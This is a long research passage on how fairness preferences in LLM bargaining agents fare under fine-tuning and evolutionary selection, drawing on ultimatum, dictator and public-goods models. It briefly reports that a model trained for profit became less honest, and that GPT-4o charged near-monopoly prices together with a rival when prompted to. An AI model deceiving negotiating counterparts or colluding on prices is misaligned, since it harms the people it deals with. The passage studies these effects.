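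The experiment compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a custom program that estimated the other players' values from their decisions and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit. Each group contained only one kind of player. With three colours of chips, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o groups achieved 62 percent. Across all versions of the game, the custom program achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45 percent.

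GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one. They were also more likely than people to propose trades that would leave them worse off. Other language models readily accepted these offers. A second prompt made the models compare several trades before choosing, but this did not improve their results much.

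These concessions are not the same as inequity aversion. A Fehr-Schmidt agent gives up money to help another player only if it is ahead, and in this game the models could not determine who was ahead because the chip values were private. Trading equal numbers of chips does not guarantee equal gains. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, and a player who values blue chips at $0.20 trades a blue chip for a green one with a player who values blue at $0.55. The first player gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.05.

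Qian and colleagues warn that more aggressive counterparts could exploit the language models' concessions. Their experiment could not test this because the custom program never traded with the models. The experiment shows that a language model can score about as well as people while making offers people would rarely make, so a designer should check the offers as well as the final payoffs.

### Profit instructions and profit training

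Fine-tuning may make a preference harder to change through instructions. Lu and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices. Some prompts subtly encouraged the firms to keep prices high together, and others stressed competition. The choice of prompt affected the original GPT-4o most, and it charged close to monopoly prices when encouraged to keep prices high. The self-interested version changed less, and the moral version changed least and kept the lowest prices with both kinds of prompt. This result is encouraging for trained preferences in general, but the firms were setting market prices, not bargaining over a fixed sum.

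Further training for profit is a stronger test than an instruction, because it changes the model itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which had no explicit fairness term, on its own earnings, and it got better prices but became less honest. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o towards self-interest using worked examples rather than a reward for profit. Neither experiment shows how long Fehr-Schmidt weights would last, because neither gave a model those weights and then trained it for profit.

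Lu and colleagues' results show how quickly the fitted weights can change. After training on 400 examples of self-interested play, GPT-4o's estimated β fell from 0.61 to 0.22, from strong guilt to weak guilt. By the formula, the model should then have offered less than half to responders who would accept less. But in the ultimatum game it proposed the equal split every time, slightly more often than before the training.

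## Selection for earnings when preferences are visible

A Fehr-Schmidt agent's weights can change without anyone intending it. If a company runs several versions of a bargaining agent and keeps copying the ones that earn the most, the surviving agents will have the envy and guilt weights that led to those earnings. When counterparts can see the weights before bargaining, a preference can raise an agent's earnings by changing what the counterparts offer.

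### Playing by utility, spreading by earnings

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to such questions. As Torsell explains in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, it gives each game two sets of payoffs. Agents choose their moves to maximise subjective utility, but each type of agent spreads according to its material payoff. The modeller works out how every pair of types would play and what each type would earn, then lets the types with above-average earnings grow as a share of the population.

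AI agents can be copied in several ways. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection within a "lineage", which can be the deployed copies of one model family or the successive versions of an agent's configuration. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each user compares payoffs with a random peer and adopts that peer's model and general instructions with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. Either process can change how agents bargain without anyone looking at their fairness weights.

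### Envy spreads and guilt disappears

In an ultimatum game where each agent is equally likely to propose or respond, an agent's envy weight α affects its earnings only when it responds, and its guilt weight only when it proposes. A proposer with a low guilt weight that sees the responder's α offers exactly the acceptance threshold, α/(1 + 2α), so a more envious responder earns more. A proposer with a high guilt weight offers half regardless of α.

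Suppose everyone has α = 1 and β = 0.6. Every proposer offers an equal split, so everyone averages 50 percent of the sum. A newcomer with α = 1 and no guilt (β = 0) still receives half as responder, but as proposer it offers only a third and keeps 66.7 percent. Its average across the two roles is 58.3 percent. The table gives the average share for several newcomers, both in this population and in one where guilt has already disappeared.

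| Newcomer's weights | Against α = 1, β = 0.6 | Against α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| α = 4, β = 0 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| α = 0, β = 0 | 58.3% | 33.3% |

At α = 1, an agent without guilt earns 8.3 points more than one with strong guilt, however common each type is. Both receive the same offers, but the guilt-free agent keeps more when it proposes. If each round of copying reproduces agents in proportion to their earnings, a guilt-free type that starts at 1 percent of the population becomes the majority after about 30 rounds. Once all agents are guilt-free, average earnings are back at 50 percent, because the type's extra earnings came entirely from other agents' shares.

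Envy doesn't increase an agent's earnings when proposers have strong guilt, because they offer half to everyone. As guilt disappears, envy begins to increase earnings. In the guilt-free population, raising α from 1 to 4 adds 5.6 percentage points to an agent's average share, and the average share of an agent with no envy drops to 33.3 percent.

Strong guilt lowers an agent's average earnings by 1/(4(1 + 2α)) of the sum, where α is the envy weight of the responders it meets. The loss is 25 percentage points if they have no envy, 8.3 at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 4, so guilt disappears fastest where responders are least envious. The weights that Lu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o (α near zero, β = 0.61) put the loss close to its maximum. Taken at face value, they would let a newcomer with the same envy and no guilt earn 73 percent of the sum on average.

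Selection always favors more envy, but the advantage shrinks as α grows. Going from α = 10 to α = 20 raises earnings by only 0.6 points, which ordinary variation could easily hide. In the long run, selection produces agents that divide the sum almost equally in the ultimatum game but would take all of it in the dictator game. A developer who tested them only in ultimatum games would see fair offers and might conclude that the guilt term was still working.

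All proposers with weak guilt offer the threshold, so the exact value of β within that range makes no difference here. It does matter in alternating offers, because an agent's own guilt lowers the value of its next proposal. Against a selfish counterpart at δ = 0.5, an agent with α = 1 gets 57.6 percent at β = 0.25 and 59.1 percent at β = 0, averaged over who proposes first. Selection could also push β below zero. Fehr and Schmidt excluded negative values, but the same formula gives the agent 62.5 percent at β = −0.5, where it enjoys being ahead.

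### One weight for both roles

When envy (the dislike of being behind) and guilt (the dislike of being ahead) have separate weights, selection can keep envy and remove guilt. In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2005) studied agents with a single weight, i, for both. Raising i gets an agent better offers as a responder, but may also make it more generous as a proposer.

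Their penalties are curved, so their results do not carry over directly to the Fehr-Schmidt formula. A responder's penalty is i times the square root of the gap, so each further unit of inequality hurts less than the one before. For the proposer, they tried both a square-root penalty and a squared one, i/4 times the square of the gap, which makes each further unit hurt more than the one before.

With the square-root version, selection in the ultimatum game settles at a weight of i = 0.354 and a 75/25 split. Just above that weight, a proposer facing an agent like itself offers 50 percent instead of 25. An agent with a slightly higher weight would gain very little as a responder and lose 25 points as a proposer, so the weight stops rising.

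With the squared version, the weight i rises without limit and the split approaches 50/50. A proposer would still voluntarily give less than an equally averse responder demands, so a higher weight brings the agent better offers without reducing its earnings when it proposes.

In the dictator game, no one can make the dictator a better offer in return, so any fairness weight strong enough to produce a gift costs the dictator money. In both versions, the dictator ends up keeping everything.

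Because real agents face more than one kind of bargain, Güth and Napel mixed the two games and required each agent to use the same weight in both. With the square-root penalty, the splits remain 75/25 in the ultimatum game and 100/0 in the dictator game. With the squared penalty, the result depends on the share of encounters that are ultimatum games, where the other side can refuse. If that share is at most 80.5 percent, the weight stays at i = 1, the highest value at which a dictator still gives nothing. Above that share, dictators begin to give. The table shows the offers implied by Güth and Napel's condition for a stable weight.

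| Ultimatum games as a share of all encounters | Offer in the ultimatum game | Offer in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80.5% | 41.4% | 0% |
| 85% | 48.0% | 29.3% |
| 90% | 49.3% | 38.3% |
| 95% | 49.9% | 44.7% |

The critical share is so high because, at i = 1, even a small increase in the weight loses about four times as much in a dictator game as it gains in an ultimatum game. Ultimatum games must therefore be about four times as common as dictator games for the increase to raise average earnings.

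Tying guilt to envy, so that an agent cannot lose one without the other, is not enough to preserve voluntary giving under the linear penalties of the Fehr-Schmidt formula. If α and β must be equal, selection raises both to 0.5, where the responder's threshold is 25 percent. It goes no further, because a proposer with a higher β would offer half. The resulting split is 75/25, the same as with Güth and Napel's square-root penalty, and the recipient in a dictator game gets nothing. To preserve voluntary giving, a designer would also need a guilt penalty that grows more steeply with the gap, and an environment in which the other side has a veto in more than about four in five encounters.

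If the weights can change independently, as in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, Güth and Napel's result matches that of the linear example. Concern about being behind becomes significant, while concern about being ahead becomes too weak to notice.

### The party without a veto

Guilt can raise a responder's earnings when there is a bystander, which it cannot do in two-party bargaining. In the three-player ultimatum game, a responder who feels guilty that the third player gets nothing needs more money to accept the deal. The proposer offers the extra money as long as this is cheaper than paying the third player.

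Güth and Napel found that selection in this game raises the guilt weight only until guilt would start to cost the agent money, but raises the envy weight without limit. In the long run, the proposer and responder each get half and the third player gets nothing. Adding ordinary ultimatum and dictator games to the mixture does not change that division.

The linear formula has the same feature. When the third player gets nothing, the responder's threshold is α/(2 + 2α − β). At α = 1, it rises from 25 percent with no guilt (β = 0) to 30 percent as β approaches two thirds, the value above which a proposer in this game would share voluntarily. A β that high reduces earnings in two-party games, where it leads the agent to offer half. If more than about 5 percent of encounters are two-party ultimatum games, agents with β just below one half earn more overall. The third player gets nothing at either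 value of β, because responders who care about it respond by demanding a larger share for themselves.

### Reciprocity under the same pressure

An agent whose penalties depend on intentions can refuse a deliberately low offer without being generous to someone who has no say. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, tested how such preferences fare under selection. They used a utility function by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher with one weight for how strongly an agent returns kindness and unkindness, and another for how much it cares about equality when nobody intended the outcome.

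In the ultimatum game, a reciprocal responder refuses low offers with some probability instead of applying a fixed threshold. With a reciprocity weight of 1, it accepts an offer of 20 percent about 42 percent of the time and always accepts offers of 29 percent or more. With a weight of 5, an offer must reach 43 percent to be certain of acceptance. Selfish proposers who see the weight make the lowest offer that is certain to be accepted, so responders with higher weights earn more.

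When agents played a mixture of ultimatum and dictator games, selection raised the reciprocity weight to the highest value the model allowed. The concern for equality as such shrank until it no longer affected behaviour. Agents divided the sum almost equally when the recipient could refuse, and took everything when it could not. They used the same settings in both games, but behaved differently because a recipient who has no choice cannot show good or bad intentions.

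Berninghaus and colleagues then imposed a minimum on the concern for equality. With a minimum of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ultimatum split became 59/41, and dictators still gave nothing as long as dictator games were common enough. Both games moved towards equal splits when the share of ultimatum games exceeded a threshold, which was about 84 percent with the strongest possible minimum and higher with weaker ones. The 84 percent figure is close to Güth and Napel's 80.5 percent, even though the preferences are quite different.

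Making the penalties depend on intentions would help against staged losses and threats of self-harm, but it does not stop selection for earnings from working against generosity. It preserves the refusal of unfair offers, as the envy term does.

### Dilemmas and public goods

Guilt does better where two parties can create value by cooperating. Müller's *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life* combines a dilemma, a coordination problem and a distribution problem. Inequality-averse individuals have an advantage everywhere in the dilemma alone, but in the distribution problem alone, inequality aversion puts those favoured by the division at a disadvantage.

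A prisoner's dilemma shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β to a Fehr-Schmidt agent, which is less than 3 if β is above 0.4. Two visibly guilty agents can therefore trust each other to cooperate and earn 3 each. When a guilty agent meets a selfish one, it sees that the other will defect and does the same, so both earn 1. Selfish agents earn 1 against everybody. Guilt raises earnings here because the agent can withhold cooperation from those who would exploit it, whereas a strong-guilt proposer in the ultimatum game offers half to everyone.

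Guilt strong enough to make an agent cooperate in a dilemma can be too weak to make it split a fixed sum equally. An agent with β = 0.45 cooperates in this dilemma but offers only the threshold in an ultimatum game, so it earns the most available in each. Weak guilt is enough for cooperation whenever two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and its victim. The harshest dilemma that Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o did not meet this condition and required a β above 0.56. Selection for cooperation supports the strong guilt that also produces equal offers only in dilemmas like that one.

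Envy can spread in public goods games where members can pay to punish free riders. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes simulations of groups of four that began without cooperation or punishment. When all agents were selfish, punishment stayed weak. When all agents disliked earning less than others, they came to spend about a quarter of the difference in contributions on punishing whoever gave less. This closely matched the results of three experiments with people.

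The simulations then tested this preference against six others, one at a time, including pure self-interest and an aversion to inequity in both directions. Each contest began with a population entirely of the rival type, and the envious type took over every time. Its members were wealthier on average, changed their behaviour less erratically and survived longer. One of the rivals was a dislike of disadvantageous inequality, which is distinct from inequity in the simulations, so the winning preference is not exactly the Fehr-Schmidt envy term.

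Selection by relative payoff also favours envy. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment in Public Good Games* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) uses a closely related model in which an agent's fitness depends on how its payoff compares with those of the others in its group. If an agent in a group of n spends 1 to destroy k of another member's payoff, it loses 1 relative to each of the n − 1 others but gains k relative to its target. Its fitness therefore rises if k is greater than n − 1 (3 in a group of four), even if the punishment never changes anyone's behaviour. An extremely envious Fehr-Schmidt agent in last place starts destroying money at the same threshold.

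When a process copies agents from a large population according to how much they earn, destroying a rival's money does not improve an agent's chance of being copied. Punishment then helps an agent only if deterring free riders earns it more than the punishment costs. A developer who lets four agents play each other and keeps the richest is much closer to Hetzer and Sornette's model, and should expect the winners to be willing to harm their rivals.

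### When the owner chooses the weights

A company can calculate the profitable weights instead of breeding agents to find them. Economists use the term strategic delegation for appointing an agent whose goals differ from the principal's own because others will react to those goals. As Ao and Wu (2026) recount in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Chaim Fershtman and colleagues showed in 1991 that publicly observable contracts with agents can serve as commitments.

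Suppose two companies care only about money and send agents to bargain by alternating offers, with δ = 0.5 and visible weights. The table gives a company's average share when each side is equally likely to propose first.

| Company's own agent | Against a selfish agent | Against an agent with α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50.0% | 40.9% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 45.8% | 45.8% |

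Of these three agents, the envious one without guilt is the most profitable whichever agent the other company uses. Both companies therefore choose it, and both are back at 50 percent. If only one of them switches back to a selfish agent, it loses 9.1 points.

In other markets this kind of race makes both owners poorer. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms whose learning agents decide how much to produce. In one example, each firm's true unit cost is 1/2, and each earns 1/36 if both report that cost to their own agents. If only one firm reports a lower cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns 1/50, 28 percent less than with honest reports. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) gives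 an exact formula for the gain from misleading one's own agent in this way.

The companies waste nothing in the bargaining race as long as both sides know the sum and the weights, because the agents still agree at once. The split also becomes fairer. The first proposer's share falls from 66.7 percent between selfish agents to 57.1 percent when both have α = 1 and no guilt, and it approaches 50 percent as the companies raise α further. Two owners who don't care about fairness therefore end up with nearly equal splits, because each uses an agent that won't accept much less than half.

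The equal split in the Fehr-Schmidt formula keeps the race to raise α harmless. However large α becomes, an agent never refuses half, so two such agents can always agree. A company that could also redefine the fair share would have a reason to do so. If its agent has α = 4 and treats 70 percent as fair, the agent refuses anything below 62 percent. A counterpart that sees this does better to accept the remaining 38 percent than to get nothing. But if both companies give their agents this standard, the agents cannot agree on any division, because each refuses anything below 62 percent.

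Owners would then be playing something close to the Nash demand game. Each sets a minimum in advance, and any two minimums that add up to exactly the whole sum are stable, however unequal. Güth and Napel mention preferences that commit an agent to its best strategy in each game, but think it unrealistic for people to have preferences tailored to every possible game. This is much more realistic for software, since a company can write the minimum into the code. Profit-seeking owners will therefore settle on Fehr-Schmidt envy only if something, such as a platform's rules, limits them to that formula.

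### Visible constraints that help the other side

Envy is profitable because it commits an agent to refuse. A visible commitment to cooperate can also bring benefits, but some of them go to people who did not make the commitment. In Ao and Wu's model, people choose between a "moral" AI, which cannot defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and an unconstrained one. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility from mutual cooperation but defect if they expect defection. Everyone can see which AI the other side has chosen, but not which type of person chose it.

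In the payoffs used above, a lone defector earns 5 and mutual cooperators earn 3 each. Suppose conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 and make up 40 percent of the population. Without the moral AI, they are too few to risk cooperating with strangers, so everyone defects and earns 1. When it is available, one equilibrium has 70 percent of conditional cooperators adopting it. The rest cooperate when they see it, and selfish people defect against it. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average, and selfish people earn 2.12.

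Everybody is better off than before, but the selfish type gains more and spreads. As conditional cooperators become rarer, fewer of them find the moral AI worthwhile. In this example, adoption reaches zero when conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population. Everyone then defects again, and fewer people remain who would want to cooperate.

Ao and Wu also considered a moral AI whose constraint occasionally fails and lets its user defect. Rare failures make the AI more attractive, because others still respond to the visible constraint while the user sometimes avoids being exploited. People therefore keep using it even when conditional cooperators are scarcer, and selection against those cooperators goes further.

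The outcome can change if people can refuse to deal with each other after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, both selfish people and cooperators adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained. Selfish people can then no longer profit from cooperators, so both types earn the same and selection between them stops. Ao and Wu also found equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this result.

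## Selection for earnings when preferences are hidden or agents are still learning

An envy weight raises an agent's earnings when proposers can see it, because they offer that agent more. If they can't see it, they make the same offer to every responder, and an agent that refuses a low offer loses the money. Its refusals may teach proposers to offer everyone more, but in a large population one agent has almost no effect on the average offer, and its rivals get the better offers too.

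### Why hidden preferences tend to disappear

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied populations that split into groups to interact. When there were many groups and agents couldn't see each other's preferences, pure self-interest resisted small numbers of newcomers in essentially any standard setting. Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that selection for earnings leads the population as a whole to a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where nobody could earn more by changing only their own action.

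A Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game can still be fair. If everyone offers half because most responders would refuse a smaller share, no proposer can gain by offering less, and envious responders lose no money because they receive no low offers. But Ely and Yilankaya also found that weak extra assumptions lead to a stricter equilibrium, which must still hold when players occasionally make mistakes. In the ultimatum game, this rules out refusing a positive offer, because a responder who refuses loses money whenever a proposer makes a low offer by accident.

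In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, a demanding type improves offers only while it is common, and selection for earnings can remove it. When responders' weights are hidden, a selfish proposer offers one third. Responders with α = 4 refuse and get nothing, so selection removes them. The other responders, with α of 0, 0.5 or 1, all accept and earn the same. But if chance or a few stray low offers reduce the α = 1 group to less than a ninth of the population, proposers do better by offering 25 percent, which the remaining α = 1 responders refuse, so they get nothing either. Once the α = 0.5 group falls below a quarter, offers drop to almost zero.

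Hiding the preference weights does not raise the earnings of a proposer with strong guilt (a high β). It still offers half when the responder would accept a third, so it loses the difference.

Random variation can make hidden fairness preferences look more durable than they are. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) re-examined a 2013 model by David Rand and colleagues in which each of 100 agents had an offer and a minimum it would accept. Mutants drew new values at random from the whole range, so their average was 50 percent, far above the level selection favours. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each mutation to ten percentage points, offers and minimums stayed lower. Without selection, the averages reach 50 percent in both versions because that is the middle of the range. A developer who finds that agents demand a fair share after noisy training should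 therefore check whether selection or noise produced the demand.

### A game where fairness needs to be visible

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, compare known and hidden preferences. Two agents bid in turn for shares of a sum that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and they learn the sum only after bidding. If it covers both bids, each agent gets its bid. Otherwise, both get nothing.

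When both agents are selfish, the first bids 50 and the second bids 25. The sum available covers both bids only a quarter of the time. A fair agent subtracts from its payoff a penalty equal to a weight times the square of the gap between the bids. If a fair agent with a weight of 1 goes second, it answers a high bid with a high bid. A selfish first bidder that knows this bids only 30, the fair agent bids 32.5, and the deal succeeds 37.5 percent of the time.

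If the first bidder doesn't know that it faces a fair agent, it bids 50 as usual. The fair agent answers with 37.5, and the deal succeeds only one time in eight. The table shows the average earnings that Kim and Lee's formulas imply for a fair newcomer in a selfish population, when each agent is equally likely to bid first.

| | Preferences known | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 9.4 | 9.4 |
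| Fair newcomer | 11.9 | 8.1 |

When agents knew each other's preferences, fair agents earned more than selfish ones against both kinds of partner at every fairness weight up to 1, and they took over the population. When preferences were hidden, only selfish agents survived in most simulations. The two types coexisted only if the fairness weight and the initial share of fair agents were both high.

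Kim and Lee conclude that even slight uncertainty about the other side's type undoes the advantage of fairness, but they solved an extreme case, in which agents know only the proportions of fair and selfish agents. They also simulated 100 agents on a circle, each dealing with its ten nearest neighbours on either side but knowing the types of only the two beside it. When the weight on fairness was high, fair agents took over if they started out common, but selfish agents mostly won if fair agents started out rare. When the weight was low, both types survived.

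The squared penalty differs from the Fehr-Schmidt term and applies even when the deal fails, but the result holds with either. If the second bidder has Fehr-Schmidt envy with α = 1 and no guilt, and a selfish first bidder knows this, both bid 33.3. If the first bidder doesn't know, it bids 50 and the envious agent responds with 37.5, the same bids as in Kim and Lee's version.

### Refusing unfair offers in small groups

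In small groups, agents that refuse unfair offers can survive even if no one can recognise them. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) uses an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, an equal split and a very small share. Each agent plays every other member of its group once in each role. Some agents accept anything, while others get extra utility from refusing an unfair offer. All are selfish as proposers.

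Suppose a group has five members and the low offer is 10 points out of 100. An agent that refuses it gives up 10 points with each of the other four members, or 40 in total. Each of those four loses the 90 points it would have kept from its proposal to the refuser. The refuser earns less than if it had accepted, but more than the members that accept low offers, so refusal spreads if selection compares the members with each other.

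Refusing a low offer, where s is the fraction of the sum offered, raises an agent's relative position if the group has fewer than 1/s members. This means fewer than 10 members for a 10 percent offer and fewer than 100 for a 1 percent offer. The same condition applies to costly punishment in Hetzer and Sornette's model.

Once about half of the group refuses low offers, selfish proposers do better to offer half. Agents who would refuse low offers then earn the same as those who would accept them, because no one makes low offers anymore. Huck and Oechssler proved that the whole population can be any size, as long as agents interact in groups smaller than the limit. With rare random changes of type and group, proposers offer half almost all the time in the long run, whatever the starting point, and they do so only because they fear refusal.

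The proof requires proposers to know how many members of their group would refuse, which Huck and Oechssler call a demanding assumption. It also assumes that proposers can offer only half or very little. If proposers could offer 30 percent, refusing that offer would improve an agent's relative position only in groups of two or three.

The agents must also bargain with the same rivals they are compared with in selection. If a company ranks its agents by what they earn from outside customers, an agent that refuses a deal hurts a customer instead of a rival and falls behind in the ranking. Group size matters among learning agents too. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that cooperation can last without information about one's partners, and that it does so more easily in small groups, because each agent has more influence on what the others experience.

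### Agents that meet their own kind

Hidden preferences can also survive if similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2012) measured this tendency in *Homo Moralis* with an index σ, which is 0 when pairing is random and 1 when each type meets only itself. If a platform paired 30 percent of agents with copies of themselves and the rest at random, σ would be 0.3.

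Selection then favours an agent that maximises a weighted average of its own material payoff, with weight 1 − σ, and the payoff it would get if the other side acted as it does, with weight σ. The second part resembles Kant's principle of acting as one would want everyone to act. The agent is purely selfish only when σ is zero.

This preference differs from inequity aversion, and it doesn't always lead agents to give. Suppose agents take turns as dictator and success is proportional to money. If everyone gave more, each agent would lose as dictator exactly what it gained as recipient, so an agent with any σ below 1 gives nothing. Agents give only if an extra unit of money is worth less to the party that already has more. For example, if success rises with the logarithm of money, the dictator gives a share of σ/(1 + σ), or 23 percent at σ = 0.3.

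*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes a related objection to explaining inequity aversion with models of kinship or population structure. These models produce altruism or spite towards a given partner, depending on how closely the two are related. Relatedness doesn't change with who is ahead, so it can't explain why an agent would help a partner when ahead and harm the same partner when behind.

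### Fair agents that learn faster

In the models so far, agents already know how to play well against the population they face. Torsell let agents learn this, and selection favored inequity aversion even though agents could not see each other's preferences.

In Torsell's version of the Nash demand game, two agents divide 10 units, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A fair agent's utility is its own payoff minus a weight times the difference between the two agents' payoffs. The weight is the same whether the agent is ahead or behind, so this is the Fehr-Schmidt utility with α = β. A selfish agent's utility is just its own payoff. Each agent plays 50 rounds with the same partner and then reproduces in proportion to its total material payoff.

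The agents learn by fictitious play, a method in which an agent counts how often its partner has made each demand and treats those frequencies as probabilities for the next round. It then picks the demand with the highest expected utility for that round alone. The agents start with random beliefs and revise them slowly. With a fairness weight of 0.25, the average totals are:

| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair partner |
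|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 228 | 223 |
| Fair agent | 236 | 234 |

An agent would get 250 if both demanded half from the start. Fair pairs come closer to this because they settle sooner, after 2.8 rounds on average, versus 6.1 for selfish pairs. Until they settle, the agents often demand too much and get nothing, or demand too little and waste part of the sum. Demanding half is a fair agent's best choice under most beliefs, while a selfish agent is quicker to switch between high and low demands.

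In mixed pairs, the fair agent gains because it concedes less often. A selfish agent demands only 2.5 once it thinks the chance of its partner demanding 7.5 has reached a cut-off between 50 and 67 percent. The exact cut-off depends on how the agent divides the remaining probability between the other two demands. A fair agent's cut-off is between 64 and 75 percent, and is higher than the selfish agent's for any given division. About 90 percent of mixed pairs settle on equal shares, 7.2 percent on a split that favours the fair agent, and 2.1 percent on one that favours the selfish agent.

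The fair type earns more against both kinds of partner, so it takes over under any process that copies higher earners faster, regardless of its starting share. By the figures in the table, a fair type that starts at 1 percent needs about 125 generations to become the majority. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 agents with random starting shares. Fair agents took over 990 of them, including 77 of the 87 in which they started with 20 or fewer members.

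In Torsell's results for guilt weights up to 1, an agent with a higher weight earns at least as much as one with a lower weight against every type of partner. Two agents with a weight of 1 always demand half and earn the full 250. Selection would therefore push the guilt weight above one half, the opposite of what happens in the ultimatum game.

### How far the learning result extends

The fair agents' advantage comes partly from their partners' mistakes in early rounds. In a much longer relationship those mistakes would matter less, and a fair newcomer's lead over selfish agents would shrink from 3.5 percent to about 2 percent. The remaining lead would come from unequal settlements, which would still favour the fair agent. Zheng and colleagues found that patient Q-learners reach mostly equal offers without any fairness weight, so adding one would bring less benefit among them.

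Fictitious play also ignores how today's demand affects the partner's later behaviour. An agent that plans ahead could keep demanding 7.5 until its partner gives in. Suppose the partner begins by thinking all three demands equally likely, with average confidence for Torsell's model. A selfish learner gives in after 26 failed rounds, so this strategy beats an equal split only if the relationship lasts more than 78 rounds. A fair learner with a weight of 0.25 gives in after 76 failed rounds, which raises the threshold to 228. With a weight of 0.5 or more, it never gives in. Fair learners are therefore harder to bully than selfish ones, although the 50-round limit is too short for the strategy to beat an equal split against either.

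The range of possible demands also matters. When the agents could demand 1, 5 or 9 units, agents in fair pairs earned 205 each and those in selfish pairs only 179, because badly matched demands reduced earnings so much. With demands of 4, 5 or 6, the advantage almost disappeared. Agents in fair pairs earned 223 each, and those in all other pairs earned 222.

All these versions let the agents demand exactly half. When they can't, the effect of a fairness weight depends on which demands are available. If the only options are 4 and 6, a fair agent with a weight of 0.25 demands 6 only if it thinks its partner is at least 70 percent likely to demand 4. The threshold for a selfish agent is 67 percent, so the fair agent concedes slightly more often. If the options are 2.5 and 7.5, the fair agent concedes less often than the selfish one because it so dislikes getting the smaller share. It demands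 7.5 if it thinks its partner is at least 25 percent likely to demand 2.5, compared with 33 percent for the selfish agent.

Torsell cautions that other types of agent and other games could change the outcome. In Torsell's game, a newcomer with a weight of 1 in a selfish population earns 240 instead of 228, a gain of 2.4 percent of the total sum. In an ultimatum game with hidden preferences, it loses 25 percent of the sum on average, because it offers half when a tiny offer would be accepted and refuses the tiny offers it receives. If more than about 9 percent of its encounters are ultimatum games of the same size, its losses exceed its gains.

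In Güth and Napel's models, agents with separate weights for envy and guilt kept their envy but lost their guilt. Torsell used a single weight for both, and so did not test whether an envious agent without guilt would beat the fair agents.

### Fixed actions

A preference that is valuable because it changes what others do loses that value when they don't respond to it. If a proposer always offers 10 percent, a responder with α = 1 rejects the offer and gets nothing, even when its envy is visible, while a selfish responder accepts and gets 10 percent.

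In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added agents with such fixed actions to a game where two players each choose a level of activity that helps or harms the other. The remaining agents maximise their own payoff plus a fixed multiple of the other player's, which is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful agents. The multiple doesn't depend on who is ahead, so these preferences are simpler than inequity aversion.

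Without the fixed actions, selection produces altruism when activity helps the other agent and spite when it harms the other agent. In one version with harmful activity, a spiteful newcomer earns 0.4 percent more because its selfish partner sees the spite, expects more activity and reduces its own, which leaves the partner earning 2.6 percent less. If the partner keeps its activity at the level two selfish agents would choose, the newcomer earns 0.2 percent less because of its spite.

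When agents can use any strategy without penalty, several strategies survive. DiGiovanni and colleagues then added a penalty for complexity. Working out the best response to each partner takes more computation than repeating one action. In a single game, even a tiny penalty for this computation leaves only one stable strategy, which is always taking the action that selfish players would choose in equilibrium.

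Across many games, a fixed-action agent needs a separate number for each game, while a utility maximiser can use the same social preference in all of them. If the penalty for each extra number is large enough, selection again favours utility maximisers with altruistic or spiteful preferences.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, which had ten agents and two games, the penalty for each extra number had to be about 100 to 200 times the penalty for the computation. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent must repeatedly learn a rule for each situation and recognise when it applies, whereas it develops a general decision procedure only once. Fixed actions still won when the two games were nearly identical or one was extremely rare. When 90 percent of encounters involved harmful activity, the stable preference was spite, and total payoffs were close to the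 lowest in the simulations.

Software can easily store a separate minimum for each market, but finding and testing the right ones takes work. A company whose agent sells one product can do that work, so it has little reason to use a general fairness formula. Such a formula is better suited to an agent that handles thousands of different kinds of deal. But DiGiovanni and colleagues did not include inequity aversion, so their result supports general social preferences, not the Fehr-Schmidt weights in particular.

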